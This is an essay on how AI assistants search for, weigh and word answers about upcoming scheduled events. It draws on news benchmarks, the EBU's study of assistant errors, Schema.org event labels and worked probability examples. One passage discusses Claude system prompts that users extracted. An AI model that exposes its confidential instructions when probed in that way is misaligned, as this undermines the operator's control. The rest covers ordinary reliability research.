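Three recent benchmarks measure how well language models find facts too new for their training data. *LiveNewsBench* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2026) draws its questions from recent news. *LiveSearchBench* (2025) uses changes to Wikidata, and *LiveBrowseComp* (Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses obscure facts from the previous 90 days.

| Benchmark | Facts date from | Right from memory | Right with search |
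|---|---|---|---|
| LiveNewsBench | November–December 2025 | 3.5–21.5% | 11–90% |
| LiveSearchBench | May–August 2025 | 2.8–7.1% | 6.7–28.4% |
| LiveBrowseComp | 90 days before the test was built | under 2% | 28.0–43.2% |

For LiveNewsBench, software gathered articles about events on Wikipedia's current-events pages, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 wrote questions that needed more than one article to answer. One of the researchers approved the 200 questions in the main test. Each model could make up to five searches and open up to five pages. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 21.5% without search, 74% with the researchers' search software, and 90% with OpenAI's own search tool. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 82% with the researchers' software but only 40% with Anthropic's tool. Zhang and colleagues could only guess at the reasons, but the differences show that the search software can matter as much as the model.

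They also varied the number of searches allowed, which provides numbers for the rule above. GPT-5.2 was wrong on 78.5% of questions with no search, 37.5% with one, 27.5% with up to three and 26% with up to five. Suppose a wrong answer loses 50 points and each search loses 1. The first search then saves an average of 20.5 points by reducing errors. The next two save 5 between them and use at most 2, but the fourth and fifth save only 0.75 and can also use 2. The assistant should therefore stop after about three searches. These questions required several articles, so finding a kick-off time should usually take fewer.

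More searching sometimes made the answers worse. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 82% with up to five searches to 67% with up to seven, too large a drop to put down to chance on 200 questions. GPT-4.1 fell by six points, which could be chance.

LiveSearchBench comes closest in design to a test of scheduled details. It compares two snapshots of Wikidata and turns new or changed entries into questions. One example asks which country will host a conference in 2026. Using standard retrieval, the largest model tested (Qwen2.5, with 14 billion parameters) correctly answered 73.3% of the simplest questions about facts from late 2021, but only 34.7% of those about facts from mid-2025. Part of this gap may come from differences in difficulty between the two sets. *LiveSearchBench* also attributes it to the small number of pages that search engines can find about new or rare subjects, a problem that matters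 for small events. All four models were small and open, so the low scores are weak evidence about the assistants that most people use in late 2026.

The low scores on LiveBrowseComp also reflect how hard its questions are, so they don't measure how likely an assistant is to find a kick-off time. Fan and colleagues dropped any question that at least one of three people could solve within 30 minutes. People who had to try for at least two hours before giving up solved 31% of the questions, while the best model, GPT-5.4, solved 43.2%.

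Two of the benchmarks deliberately leave out answers that may change, which is a more serious limitation for questions about schedules. Fan and colleagues removed live standings and box-office totals, for example, and Zhang and colleagues say they are working on a separate test for changing answers. LiveSearchBench includes facts that have changed, but it marks each answer against a single snapshot. A model could therefore do well on all three and still give a kick-off time that has since changed.

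### Searching to confirm a guess

Fan and colleagues also found that models often use the web to check an answer they already have in mind. They first tested six models without any tools on questions from BrowseComp, an older search benchmark. The models solved 26.1% of the questions on average, counting a question as solved if any of four attempts was right. The researchers then gave the models a search tool but removed every document that supported the right answer. The average fell to 6.2%, so searching without useful documents was much worse than not searching.

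Fan and colleagues then traced where the key information in each query came from. More than half of the queries contained information that had first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in a search result, and the share rose as the search went on. When a search returned supporting evidence, the four models they examined used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

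The fall from 26.1% to 6.2% may be less bad than it looks. The test gives no credit to a model that drops its guess because it finds no support, just as it gives none to a model that picks up a wrong answer from an irrelevant page. But for an upcoming event, dropping the guess may be the right thing to do. At Jurilovca, the lack of any announcement from the town hall was the best evidence that there was no festival. The figures for queries and unused evidence are harder to excuse.

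This habit is especially risky for schedules because the old answer was often correct once. In the invented example of the match on 19 December, the league first listed a 3 pm kick-off and later changed it to 8 pm. An assistant that remembers 3 pm and searches for "19 December 3 pm kick-off" will tend to find articles from July that give the old time. It would do better to leave the time out and search for the league's current fixture list.

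### What Anthropic tells Claude about searching

*Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (Willison, 2026) describes Anthropic as the only major AI lab that publishes the system prompts of its chat products. But Anthropic says it publishes only one version for current models, which it uses in some chats with web search off. It does not publish the versions for chats with search on, so most of its rules on when Claude should search are not public.

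When Claude can't search, Anthropic's instructions in the September prompt for Fable 5.1 are to give its latest information from before the cutoff, note that this may be outdated, and point the user to web search. That is sensible, although it leaves the checking to the user.

In April 2026, Anthropic's *System Prompts* told Claude Opus 4.7 to try a tool that could supply missing information before asking the user for it, and to search again if the results were off-target. The prompt for Claude Opus 5 has a notice about US export controls on Anthropic's models, which came after the model's training. In it, Anthropic tells Claude that the situation may have changed and to check for newer information when it can search. The same instruction would suit any scheduled detail.

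Users have extracted other instructions from Claude. *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (Breunig, 2026) compares two of these extracted system prompts. In the Fable 5 prompt, Anthropic told Claude to make one tool call for a single fact, three to five for a medium task and five to ten for deeper research. The Fable 5.1 prompt replaces these numbers with "as many tool calls as needed to answer well, and no more". Breunig suspects that Claude had been following the numbers too literally.

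If the extracted texts are accurate, the change should help Claude answer questions about schedules. A kick-off time looks like a single fact, but one search may return only an old preview, and the looser rule lets Claude search again. Neither passage mentions the harm a wrong answer would do to the user, which matters at least as much as how complex the question is.

Claude's account of its own instructions is weaker evidence than what Anthropic publishes, because a model's account can be wrong. Willison questioned Fable 5.1, and according to its answer, its search guidelines were in a separate block outside the published prompt. In April, Willison had asked Claude to list its tools, and the list included tools for searching the web, opening web pages and fetching sports data. If the sports tool uses a current fixture list, it would be better than a general search for finding kick-off times.

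### The case against always searching

An assistant could avoid most of these decisions by searching every time. One objection is that the user has to wait and the company has to pay for both the search and the extra text the model reads. Zhang and colleagues wrote their own search software because existing tools, built for long research reports, were too slow and expensive for short factual questions.

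Searching can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. This could explain some of the losses when Fan and colleagues removed the useful documents, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's drop after more than five searches. *LiveSearchBench* reports that on older question sets, several attempts from memory often matched or beat a single attempt with search, partly because search could bring in distracting or outdated pages. An assistant that searched for the Jurilovca festival in August 2026 could easily have found the travel agencies' posters.

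These are good reasons not to search for the boiling point of water, but they are much weaker for upcoming events. When a model already knows the answer, searching can barely improve its accuracy and may reduce it. Without search, the models in LiveNewsBench were wrong at least 78.5% of the time about news after their cutoffs, so even a fairly unreliable search was an improvement. The risk of finding bad pages isn't a good reason to rely on memory either, because the model learned from older web pages.

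Companies can also reduce the delay and cost of searching. Thousands of people may ask about the same match, and software that checks the league's fixture list once an hour can answer them all from a saved copy. At a hazard rate of 0.05 a week, the chance that a kick-off time changes in a given hour is about 3 in 10,000. The software should check more often on days when the league is due to make changes.

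## Which source to believe

A search for an upcoming event often returns pages with conflicting details. One may give last year's date, another may name a host who has since dropped out, and the top result may be a copy of either. To choose between them, the assistant has to work out how and when each publisher learned the detail.

### Who learns of a change first

The deciding source is the first to know about a change because it makes the change. Everyone else finds out later, and each step between the decision and a page adds delay and another chance of a mistake. This gives a rough order of authority:

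| Source | How it learns of a change | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding source, such as a league or broadcaster | Makes the change | Leaves an old page online |
| Partner with a direct feed, such as an official ticket seller | Receives data from the deciding source | The feed stops or leaves out some details |
| Established news organisation | Press releases and interviews | The article stays as it was on the day |
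| Listing site | Copies other pages | Copies an old date or the wrong year |
| Rumour, such as an unsigned post | Unknown | Somebody may have made it up |

Different people or organisations may decide different details of an event, so an assistant has to rank its sources separately for each detail. Some people can rule a detail out but not confirm it. If a presenter's agent tells a newspaper that she has left a show, the assistant should believe the agent over an older page on the broadcaster's website, because she can withdraw without the broadcaster's permission. But the agent cannot appoint her successor, so the agent's guess about who will replace her is only a rumour.

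The organiser's stake in an event makes it the best source for the date, though it is a poor source on whether the event will be any good. In most other news questions, a source's stake in the subject is a reason for caution. The European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, gives an example in its *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a catalogue of the mistakes that assistants make with news. When Google's Gemini explained what the chipmaker Nvidia is famous for, half its sources came from Nvidia, and a journalist at the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle thought the answer read like a press release.

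A direct feed helps only if the assistant uses it. According to the marketing news site PPC Land (2026), people who manage business listings have seen wrong phone numbers in Google's AI Overview even though the right ones were in Google's own business records.

Several weak sources can together provide strong evidence, but only if they are independent. Suppose a match is equally likely to start at 3 pm or 8 pm, and a typical listing site is right 80% of the time. If one site gives 8 pm, the odds in favor of 8 pm are 4 to 1. If three sites that checked separately all give 8 pm, the odds are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, a probability of 98.5%. If two of the three copied the other, the odds are still 4 to 1.

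Copying can be hard to spot. The EBU toolkit describes the assistant Perplexity crediting the Belgian broadcaster RTBF with articles that came almost entirely from news agencies. An assistant that found the same agency text on two sites could easily count it as two sources. Gemini supported a claim about Greenland with a link to another of its own answers.

A high search ranking isn't evidence of authority either. *YouTube ran highlights for Club World Cup games before they were played* (Mantzarlis, 2025) describes a video of Juventus against Manchester City that was the top result for the match on Google's video tab. More than 700,000 people had watched these supposed highlights of a 3–2 game, although the teams had not yet played. City's coach was wearing a puffer jacket, even though the match was scheduled for Florida in June, and the commentators named a goalkeeper who played for Newcastle.

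Mantzarlis blames "data voids", which are searches with few or no genuine results. Upcoming events often create them. Nobody can publish real highlights before a match, so a fake has no competition, and its popularity shows only that many people were looking. The same is true of a fake line-up before the organiser announces the real one.

### Why the newest page can be wrong

Choosing the most recent page is a sensible first guess because an old page cannot contain a later change, but it fails when the new page repeats old information. An entertainment site may publish a guide to an awards show in December and take the host's name from an October press release, so the evidence date for the host is October. A site may also put a new date on an old article after correcting a spelling mistake.

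Such a guide should barely lower the assistant's confidence in an official announcement, because the guide would probably look the same whether or not the announcement was still correct. Suppose the broadcaster named a new host in November, and the assistant puts the odds that the new host is still the right one at 99 to 1. It then finds the December guide, which names the old host. If 60% of such guides copy old information without checking, there was a 60% chance of seeing the old name even though the host had changed. If the broadcaster had gone back to the old host, the guide would almost certainly have named them. The odds therefore fall to 99 × 0.6 to 1, or about 59 to 1, and the new host is still about 98% likely.

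Official pages can be out of date too. A broadcaster may announce a new host in a press release but leave the old name on the programme's page, perhaps because different staff maintain them. The assistant should therefore look for the organisation's latest statement and not trust everything on its website equally.

Search engines can favour newer pages automatically, but this can also push current information out of the results. *HOH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with questions about facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia. A language model wrote the questions, and the search engine held both current and older versions of the articles. With no preference for newer pages, the top five results included a current version for 87% of questions and an outdated one for 88%. When the search engine ranked older pages lower, outdated versions appeared for only 50%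 of questions, but current versions appeared for only 70%.

Preferring newer pages removed many wrong pages but also lost the right one for about 17% of questions. The test conditions favored this approach, because the newer version of an article was always the correct one. On the open web, preferring newer pages would also promote guides published in December that contain information from October.

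### Settling a conflict between two pages

When two pages disagree, an assistant can work through four questions:

1. Are both pages about the same event and the same edition of it?
2. Which publisher can change this detail?
3. When did somebody make each statement, as opposed to publishing the page?
4. Does either page mention the other version and replace it?

An assistant should first check whether a page is about the right event, because a page about something else can look authoritative, recent and precise. In July 2026 Google's AI Overview gave 31 July as the closing date of Anna Mae's, a bakery and restaurant in Millbank, Ontario. The Anna Mae's that was closing was in Illinois. CTV News reports that the Ontario owner, Amanda Herrfort, saw a screenshot of the summary on 18 July, after customers had begun to ask about the closure. PPC Land, relaying a CBC News report of 23 July, adds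 that people kept emailing, phoning and coming in to ask, even after Herrfort started an online campaign to deny it.

A Google spokesperson said that such problems can arise when the web lacks good information on a topic. Herrfort said the bakery's own website was correct. But few businesses announce that they are staying open, so a search for a closing date would mostly have returned results about the bakery in Illinois. Comparing the towns would have shown that these were two different bakeries.

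News 5 Cleveland reports that Google's summary described the Viridian Bookshop in Willoughby, Ohio, as permanently closed at number 4041, when the shop was open at number 4081. Nobody has established the cause, but an assistant that finds a mismatch like this should check whether it has the right record.

The usual mistake with recurring events is answering about the wrong one. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the study behind the toolkit, includes a question about who won Portugal's legislative elections. Microsoft's Copilot gave the 2024 result, although Portugal had voted again in May 2025, a month before the question was asked.

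The date of a statement matters because words such as "now" and "this weekend" refer to the day somebody wrote them. In the same study, Copilot answered a question about bird flu by stating that a vaccine trial was "underway in Oxford". Its source was a BBC article from 2006.

This example, with invented names, applies the four questions to a change of host. Suppose a user asks on 6 December 2026 who will host an awards ceremony on 24 January 2027, and the assistant finds four pages.

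| Page | Date on the page | Host |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcaster's first press release | 14 October | Ruth Hallam |
| Broadcaster's second press release | 25 November | Owen Pryce, replacing Ruth Hallam |
| Entertainment site's viewing guide | 2 December | Ruth Hallam |
| Broadcaster's programme page | None | Ruth Hallam |

Three of the four pages name Hallam, including the newest one and an official one. An assistant that followed the majority or trusted the newest page would get the answer wrong.

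All four pages give the date of the January 2027 ceremony, so they are about the same edition. The broadcaster chooses the host, so its press releases rank above the entertainment site's guide. The guide also quotes the October release in its paragraph about Hallam, so its evidence date is 14 October. The remaining page, the programme page, comes from the broadcaster but has no date.

The November release settles the conflict because it mentions both hosts. Whoever wrote that Pryce is replacing Hallam knew about the earlier choice, so the release must be later than that choice. A page that names only Hallam could easily date from before the change. This reasoning works even when neither page has a date, which makes it the most useful of the four checks. If the broadcaster had since gone back to Hallam, a page would probably mention Pryce's departure.

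The procedure does not always produce a name. Suppose the November release did not exist, and the assistant found only a newspaper report in which Hallam's agent said she had pulled out. Hallam can make that decision, so the assistant should stop naming her as host. Nobody has named a replacement, so the assistant should conclude that the show has no confirmed host.

### Labels that software can read

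Organisers can also publish changes in a form that software can read directly. Schema.org is a shared vocabulary for describing the contents of web pages, and it includes labels for the status of an event. Google's *Event (Event) structured data* explains how sites should use them if they want their events to appear in Google's event listings:

| Status | Meaning | What the site should do with the dates |
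|---|---|---|
| EventScheduled | The event is on as planned | Give the start date |
| EventPostponed | The event is off for now, with no new date | Keep the old start date |
| EventRescheduled | The event has a new date | Give the new start date and, if it wishes, the previous one |
| EventCancelled | The event is off | Google's example keeps the original date |

An assistant must read an event's status together with its date. Under Google's rules, a postponed event keeps its old start date, so software that reads only the date would send people to an event that is not happening. Under Schema.org's definitions in *EventStatusType*, however, sites should record the old date as the previous start date, a field that Google reserves for rescheduled events. An assistant may therefore find the old date in either field.

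Pages that nobody updates are the bigger problem. If a site gives no status, Google treats the event as going ahead on schedule. So if an organiser cancels an event but forgets to update the website, software reads the old page as confirmation.

The more often organisers update the "scheduled" status, the more an assistant can trust it. If organisers cancel 5 of every 100 events and change the label for 3 of those 5, software still reads 97 events as scheduled, including 2 that are cancelled. An event labelled "scheduled" then has about a 2% chance of being cancelled, compared with 5% for all events. If organisers change only 1 label in 5, that chance is about 4%, so the label is barely useful. A "cancelled" label is much stronger evidence because somebody had to add it deliberately.

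None of the fields that Google describes records when somebody last confirmed the event's status. An "EventScheduled" label looks the same whether the organiser entered it yesterday or a year ago, so an assistant needs the date of the page's last real change or, better, two snapshots of the schedule to compare.

The *previousStartDate* field could help, since it shows that the organiser has already moved the event and gives the assistant a date to reject on other pages. But by Google's count for July 2026, only 1,000 to 10,000 web domains used it, compared with 100,000 to 1 million for *eventStatus*. Some of that gap is expected because most events keep their dates, but the field is also optional.

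Even careful publishers make mistakes with these fields. One of Google's examples describes a rescheduled event that starts in July 2020, ends in July 2025 and was previously due to start in March 2025, evidently because somebody updated two of the dates and missed the third. An assistant can catch errors like this by checking that the start comes before the end.

An assistant should also doubt a listed start time of midnight. Google asks sites to leave the time out if they don't know it, but some software fills the gap with 00:00. If the site also marks that time as Greenwich Mean Time, an event in California appears to start at 5 pm the day before.

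Google also tells sites not to label travel packages as events. Labeling a coach trip to Jurilovca as an event would have broken that rule, but the rule doesn't apply to printed posters. An updated label on a web page helps only if somebody reads the page again, unlike the update messages that calendar apps exchange.

### When there is no announcement

Organisers seldom forget to announce an event that is going ahead but often neglect to say when one is off, so the lack of an announcement can be good evidence that an event will not take place. Suppose an organiser holds an annual event in 90% of years. A week before the usual date, there is no official announcement in 5% of the years when the event goes ahead and in 90% of the years when it does not. In the other 10% of the years without an event, the organiser has announced one that it later calls off.

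For 1,000 events like this, the numbers are:

| | Held | Not held |
|---|---|---|
| All events | 900 | 100 |
| No official notice a week before | 45 | 90 |

Of the 135 events without a notice, only 45 go ahead. The same calculation with probabilities is:

P(held, given no notice) = (0.9 × 0.05) ÷ (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.045 ÷ 0.135 = 1/3

Because the notice is missing, the chance that the event is on has fallen from 90% to 33%. An assistant that answers from the event's history alone would still say that it is on.

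Silence means much less when the event is further away. The figures for earlier dates in this table are also assumptions, but they show the pattern:

| Time before the event | No notice yet, if held | No notice yet, if not held | Chance that it is on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | 60% | 95% | 85% |
| One month | 20% | 92% | 66% |
| One week | 5% | 90% | 33% |

An assistant can estimate the figures for a real event from the organiser's past behaviour. Silence a week before a festival is alarming if the town hall announced each of the last eight at least six weeks ahead, but normal if it usually puts up a poster three days before.

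The calculation also assumes that the assistant finds any notice that exists. Suppose its search misses 30% of existing notices. It would then find nothing in 33.5% of the years when the event is held and in 93% of the others. After a search that finds nothing, the chance that the event is on would be 76% instead of 33%. A quick search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that the event is off, and the assistant should check where the organiser normally posts its news before drawing a conclusion.

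Assistants sometimes miss pages that exist. The EBU toolkit reports that Perplexity told the Portuguese broadcaster RTP that it had no coverage of a topic, although RTP had published several articles on it. Perplexity also told the Norwegian broadcaster NRK that there was no NRK coverage of an earthquake, then listed NRK's pages among its search results.

The toolkit's third example shows faulty reasoning, though the search may have been fine. Perplexity found nothing on the Georgian broadcaster's site about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, and answered that, according to the broadcaster, he had not. The journalist who reviewed the answer called this a logical error. The festival calculation avoids this error because it uses an estimate of how often the organiser would publish a notice. A broadcaster doesn't have to cover every story, so the lack of a report on its site is much weaker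 evidence than the lack of a notice from the organiser.

The meaning of silence also depends on what happens if nobody does anything. A festival takes place only if someone organises it, so a lack of news is evidence that it won't take place. A bakery stays open unless the owner decides to close it, and an owner who planned to close in two weeks would probably tell the customers. Herrfort pointed out that the bakery's website and Facebook page didn't mention closing, which should have counted as evidence against the closing date. Likewise, if a broadcaster has named a host and announced nothing since, the host is usually still in place.

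### What outdated pages do to an answer

Even if a search finds the right page, the model may use the wrong one. Ouyang and colleagues tested this on 10,000 questions with three open language models. They gave each model one passage with the current answer and another that was either outdated or on a similar subject but without the answer. They also supplied the current date and the date each passage was last modified, and told the models to prefer the most current information.

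| Model | Right with a passage on a similar subject | Right with an outdated passage, newest first | Right with an outdated passage, oldest first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 93% | 90% | 75% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 90% | 71% | 64% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | 80% | 42% | 70% |

A single outdated passage did more harm than several useless ones. The largest model still got 93% right with six passages on similar subjects. The order of the passages also mattered a great deal, and the best order depended on the model. Both Llama models did better when the current passage came first, while Qwen did far better when it came last. A developer therefore has to test the order for each model or remove outdated passages before they reach the model.

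The models gave more wrong answers when the search found only outdated passages than when it found nothing useful. Without useful passages, they often replied that they did not know. An old fixture list can therefore lead to more wrong answers about a schedule than having no list.

Ouyang and colleagues also checked whether the models could tell which passage was current. When the largest model recognised that one passage was current and the other outdated, it answered 93% of the questions correctly. When it recognised only the outdated one, it was right 52% of the time and wrong 36% of the time. The questions in the second case may have been harder, which could explain some of the difference, but the result suggests that a model can notice that a passage is old and still repeat what is in it. Having ordinary software compare the dates and discard replaced listings would be safer.

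The models tested were from 2024, and the largest did far better than the small ones, so current assistants probably do better too. The outdated passages came from earlier versions of the same Wikipedia article, which made the test harder than using real web pages because the passages were almost identical to the current ones and gave the model few clues apart from the date. But every passage had a reliable date, which real web pages often lack, and that made the test easier.

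### How often assistants get their sources wrong

The BBC-led EBU study examined assistants that the public uses. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated more than 3,000 answers that the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave in May and June 2025. The main figures come from 2,709 answers to 30 questions that all the broadcasters used. The journalists found at least one significant issue, meaning one that could materially mislead the user, in 45% of these answers. They found serious sourcing problems in 31% and major accuracy issues in 20%.

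Gemini had serious sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, while the other assistants had them in 15% to 24%. Without Gemini, the overall figure would have been about 18%. But all four assistants had major accuracy issues in 18% to 22% of their answers, so Gemini's poor sourcing did not come with many more factual errors. Whether an answer has a good link doesn't settle whether it is correct.

The headline of the EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), overstates misrepresentation by putting it at 45%, because that figure includes answers whose only serious fault was a missing or faulty source. The broadcasters also asked the assistants to use the broadcasters' own coverage where possible, which most users would not do and which may have added to the sourcing problems. The journalists were judging products that compete with their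 employers for readers, although many of the errors they describe are easy to verify.

Some of those errors came from outdated information. Copilot named Francis as the current pope in an answer that also gave the date of his death. The Finnish broadcaster Yle noted that assistants often combined articles from different dates when a story was still developing. An assistant makes the same mistake when it takes the date of a match from one page and the venue from another page that the league has since replaced.

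The results are more encouraging for questions about schedules. One of the 30 questions asked how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, then a year away. Leaving sourcing aside, 9% of the answers had a significant issue, the lowest share for any question. The share was 47% for a question about the number of deaths in an earthquake in Myanmar. The organisers had settled the World Cup hosts years before, and many articles had reported the number, whereas the death toll had changed from day to day. For questions about a detail that changed last week, the share is likely to be closer to 47% than to 9%.

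Assistants had improved since the BBC's first study, which used answers from December 2024. Among the answers the BBC reviewed, the share with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%, and the share with major accuracy problems from 31% to 25%. The first study used paid versions of three of the assistants and the second used free ones, so the real improvement may have been larger.

The rates for late 2026 could be quite different, since the free version of ChatGPT in the study ran on GPT-4o. The EBU said in October 2025 it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the original figures in July 2026.

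A newer test is *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first benchmark report from the British fact-checking charity Full Fact. According to Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds*, the charity audited five leading models over ten weeks and found persistent failures on civic facts that change over time. An AI tool drafted the Disrupts article from the charity's announcement and an editor checked it, so the article is weaker evidence than the EBU's published data.

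## How to word the answer

Even after an assistant has chosen a source and found the correct kick-off time, poor wording can lead a user to take that time as final when it isn't, or to miss it among the warnings.

### The parts of an answer

A full answer has six parts. Suppose a user asks on 6 December 2026 about the invented match on 19 December. The league lists it for 8 pm, but a broadcaster has until 10 December to decide whether to move it to 5.30 pm.

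| Part | For this match | When to leave it out |
|---|---|---|
| The detail | 8 pm | Only if the organiser hasn't set one |
| Its status | Provisional | If it is confirmed |
| Who says so | The league's fixture list | If a link next to the detail makes it obvious |
| As-of date | 6 December | If the assistant has just checked a live listing and no change is due |
| What could change it | The broadcaster's choice | If no decision is due and the revision risk is low |
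| When and where to check again | The fixture list, after 10 December | If there is nothing in particular to wait for |

Here, a detail is "confirmed" if the deciding source has announced it and has no further decision about it due. It is "provisional" if the source has announced it but a known decision could still change it, and "not announced" if the source has published nothing about it. Calling a detail confirmed doesn't guarantee it, since a confirmed host can still fall ill. An answer about several details should give the status of each. "The date and the stadium are confirmed, but the kick-off time isn't" is more useful than a general warning at the end.

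The as-of date should be the date of the evidence, not the day of the question. If the assistant reads the league's live fixture list on 6 December, "as of 6 December" is accurate because the league keeps that list current. If that day it instead reads a press release the broadcaster issued on 25 November, it should say "as of 25 November", because a later date would make the information look more recent than it is.

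The detail should normally come first, because the user asked for it and somebody listening to a voice assistant may not wait for the rest. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a February 2026 update meant to make a ChatGPT model put the most important information first more reliably. When the organiser has announced nothing, the answer should say so first. If an answer about a festival opens with last year's date, some users will stop reading there and travel on the wrong weekend, or to a festival that isn't happening.

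### What a caveat is worth

Whether to include a warning depends on the revision risk and on what a mistake would cost. A rule like the one for searching works here too. A caveat is worth including when:

revision risk × chance that the user checks again because of it × loss avoided > time taken to read it

Suppose the caveat takes 5 seconds to read and prompts half of users to check again. As in the search example, a wrong answer wastes 50 minutes for somebody who travels and 1 minute for somebody who is only curious. Assume that the match has a 20% chance of moving before the broadcaster chooses, and 0.5% once the broadcaster has left it at 8 pm. The average time saved is then:

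| User | Before the choice | After the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Travelling to the match | 5 minutes | 7.5 seconds |
| Only curious | 6 seconds | 0.15 seconds |

Before 10 December, the caveat is worth reading for both users, but only barely for the curious one. Afterwards it helps only the traveller, and only slightly. If one user in twenty is travelling, the caveat saves an average of about 21 seconds per user before 10 December and half a second after. The assistant should include the caveat on 6 December and drop it on 11 December, unless the user has mentioned a trip.

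The figure for how many users check again is a guess, and the actual number probably depends heavily on how the warning is worded. A warning with a date and a place to look should get more users to check again than one without them.

### Time zones

A start time is incomplete without a time zone, unless the user and the event are obviously in the same one. The safest form gives the time at the venue, names the place and adds the user's local time if it differs. For example, "8.20 pm in Cleveland, which is 1.20 am on Monday in London" also shows that the date changes. Place names are clearer than abbreviations, since CST can mean Central Standard Time in North America or China Standard Time.

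The assistant should convert the time using the rules for the day of the event, because the clocks may change before then. Suppose somebody in London asks on 6 March 2027 when to watch the live broadcast of a concert that starts at 7 pm in New York on 20 March. New York is five hours behind London on the day of the question but will be four hours behind on the day of the concert, because American clocks are due to go forward on 14 March and British clocks on 28 March. The concert therefore starts at 11 pm in London. An assistant that used the five-hour gap would say midnight, and the user would miss the first hour.

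If the assistant doesn't know where the user is, it can give the time in the venue's time zone and tell the user that it has done so. Asking first would usually waste the user's time. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave, takes this approach to a similar problem (OpenAI, 2025). If a user asks about colleges in Rochester, the model should assume Rochester, New York, and invite the user to correct it, instead of asking which Rochester the user means.

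### Three worked answers

The first example is the invented awards ceremony on 24 January 2027. The broadcaster announced on 25 November that Owen Pryce would replace Ruth Hallam as host, and on 6 December a user asks who is hosting. A weak answer would be: "It looks like Owen Pryce may be hosting, but hosts can change, so please check official sources." The assistant has already checked the official source, and it leaves the user less certain than the evidence justifies. A better answer is:

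> Owen Pryce. The broadcaster announced on 25 November that Pryce is replacing Ruth Hallam.

This answer leaves out any warning, because no decision about the host is due and the user can do little about an illness in January. It mentions Hallam because several pages still name her, and a user who saw one might otherwise think the assistant had made a mistake.

The second user asks when the match on 19 December starts. A weak answer would be: "The match kicks off at 8 pm. Please note that details may change." Suppose that there are five matches at 8 pm that day and the broadcaster always moves one of them. A better answer is:

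> It's currently listed for 8 pm UK time, but that isn't final. The broadcaster will move one of that day's five 8 pm matches to 5.30 pm, and it has until Thursday 10 December to choose. You can check the league's fixture list after that. If you have to book a train now, one that gets you there by 5 pm will work for either time.

The user can work out from "one of that day's five" that the chance of a move is roughly one in five. That is only right if the matches are equally likely to move, so an assistant that knows this is the biggest match of the day should say that it is more likely to move than the others. The last sentence is only needed if the user is travelling, but then it is probably the most useful one, because it gives them a plan that works whatever the broadcaster decides.

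The third user asks on 6 December when the Wexcombe Lantern Fair is this year. The council has held this invented fair on the second Saturday of December for many years and usually announces it in early November, but this year it has published nothing. A weak answer would be: "The Wexcombe Lantern Fair takes place on Saturday 12 December 2026. Check the website for the latest details." The assistant has worked out that date from past years, and nobody has announced it. A better answer is:

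> I can't find any announcement of a fair this year, and the council's events page had nothing about it when I checked today. The council usually announces it by early November, so it may not be happening. Last year's fair was on 13 December 2025. I'd phone the council before making plans.

With the figures assumed earlier for an annual event with no notice a week before, the fair has about a one in three chance of going ahead. The assistant could give that number only if it had counted how often this council gives no notice before a fair that goes ahead. "It may not be happening" is vaguer but needs less evidence. The answer also gives the full date of last year's fair, including the year, so that nobody mistakes it for this year's.

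### Why "details may change" is useless on every answer

A warning is informative only if the assistant gives it more often when a change is likely. Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions and 10 of the details later change. If every answer carries the warning, a user who sees it still knows only that the chance of a change is 10%. If the assistant instead puts the warning on only 20 answers, and 8 of the 10 changes are among them, a user learns something whether or not the warning appears, because a detail with it has a 40% chance of changing (8 in 20) and one without it has a 2.5% chance (2 in 80).

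Putting the same warning under every answer also does harm, because people will probably stop reading it and then miss it when it matters. A company may still like it because it provides an excuse when an answer is wrong. If ChatGPT had added "details may change" to its answer about Jurilovca, the warning would not have given anyone a reason to phone the town hall.

It is best to give both the cause of a possible change and its probability when the assistant has a sound basis for the number. A user who reads that the broadcaster will decide by 10 December knows when to look again and what to look for, but not whether a change is likely. Knowing only that there is a 20% chance of a change, they can decide whether to buy a refundable ticket, but they might check every day for two weeks. If the assistant has no sound basis for a probability, it should give the cause alone, because an invented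 percentage looks like the result of a count.

### How people read expressed uncertainty

People tend to trust an assistant's answers more than they should. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) asked participants to estimate how likely language models' answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions were to be right. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence, derived from the probabilities the models gave to possible answers. When participants saw the models' usual explanations, they overestimated the models' accuracy. Their estimates also distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' internal confidence did.

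The researchers then reworded the explanations to match the model's confidence, using phrases that ranged from unsure to sure. Both gaps narrowed, which is good evidence that wording can make users' beliefs more accurate. But this works only if the assistant has a good measure of confidence. For a scheduled detail, that measure should come from the organiser's rules and past changes, not from the model's own uncertainty.

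Steyvers and colleagues also found that longer explanations made people more confident even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. This is a reason to leave out details the user doesn't need. A six-part answer about a host could seem more reliable than a one-line answer based on the same press release.

A hedge in the first person can make people more careful. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, ran an experiment in which 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...", participants agreed with it less often and got more questions right. They seem to have improved because they relied less on its wrong answers, although they still relied on them to some extent. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but..." had similar but weaker effects that were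 not statistically significant. This doesn't prove that the first person works better, because the difference between the two kinds of phrase may not itself be significant.

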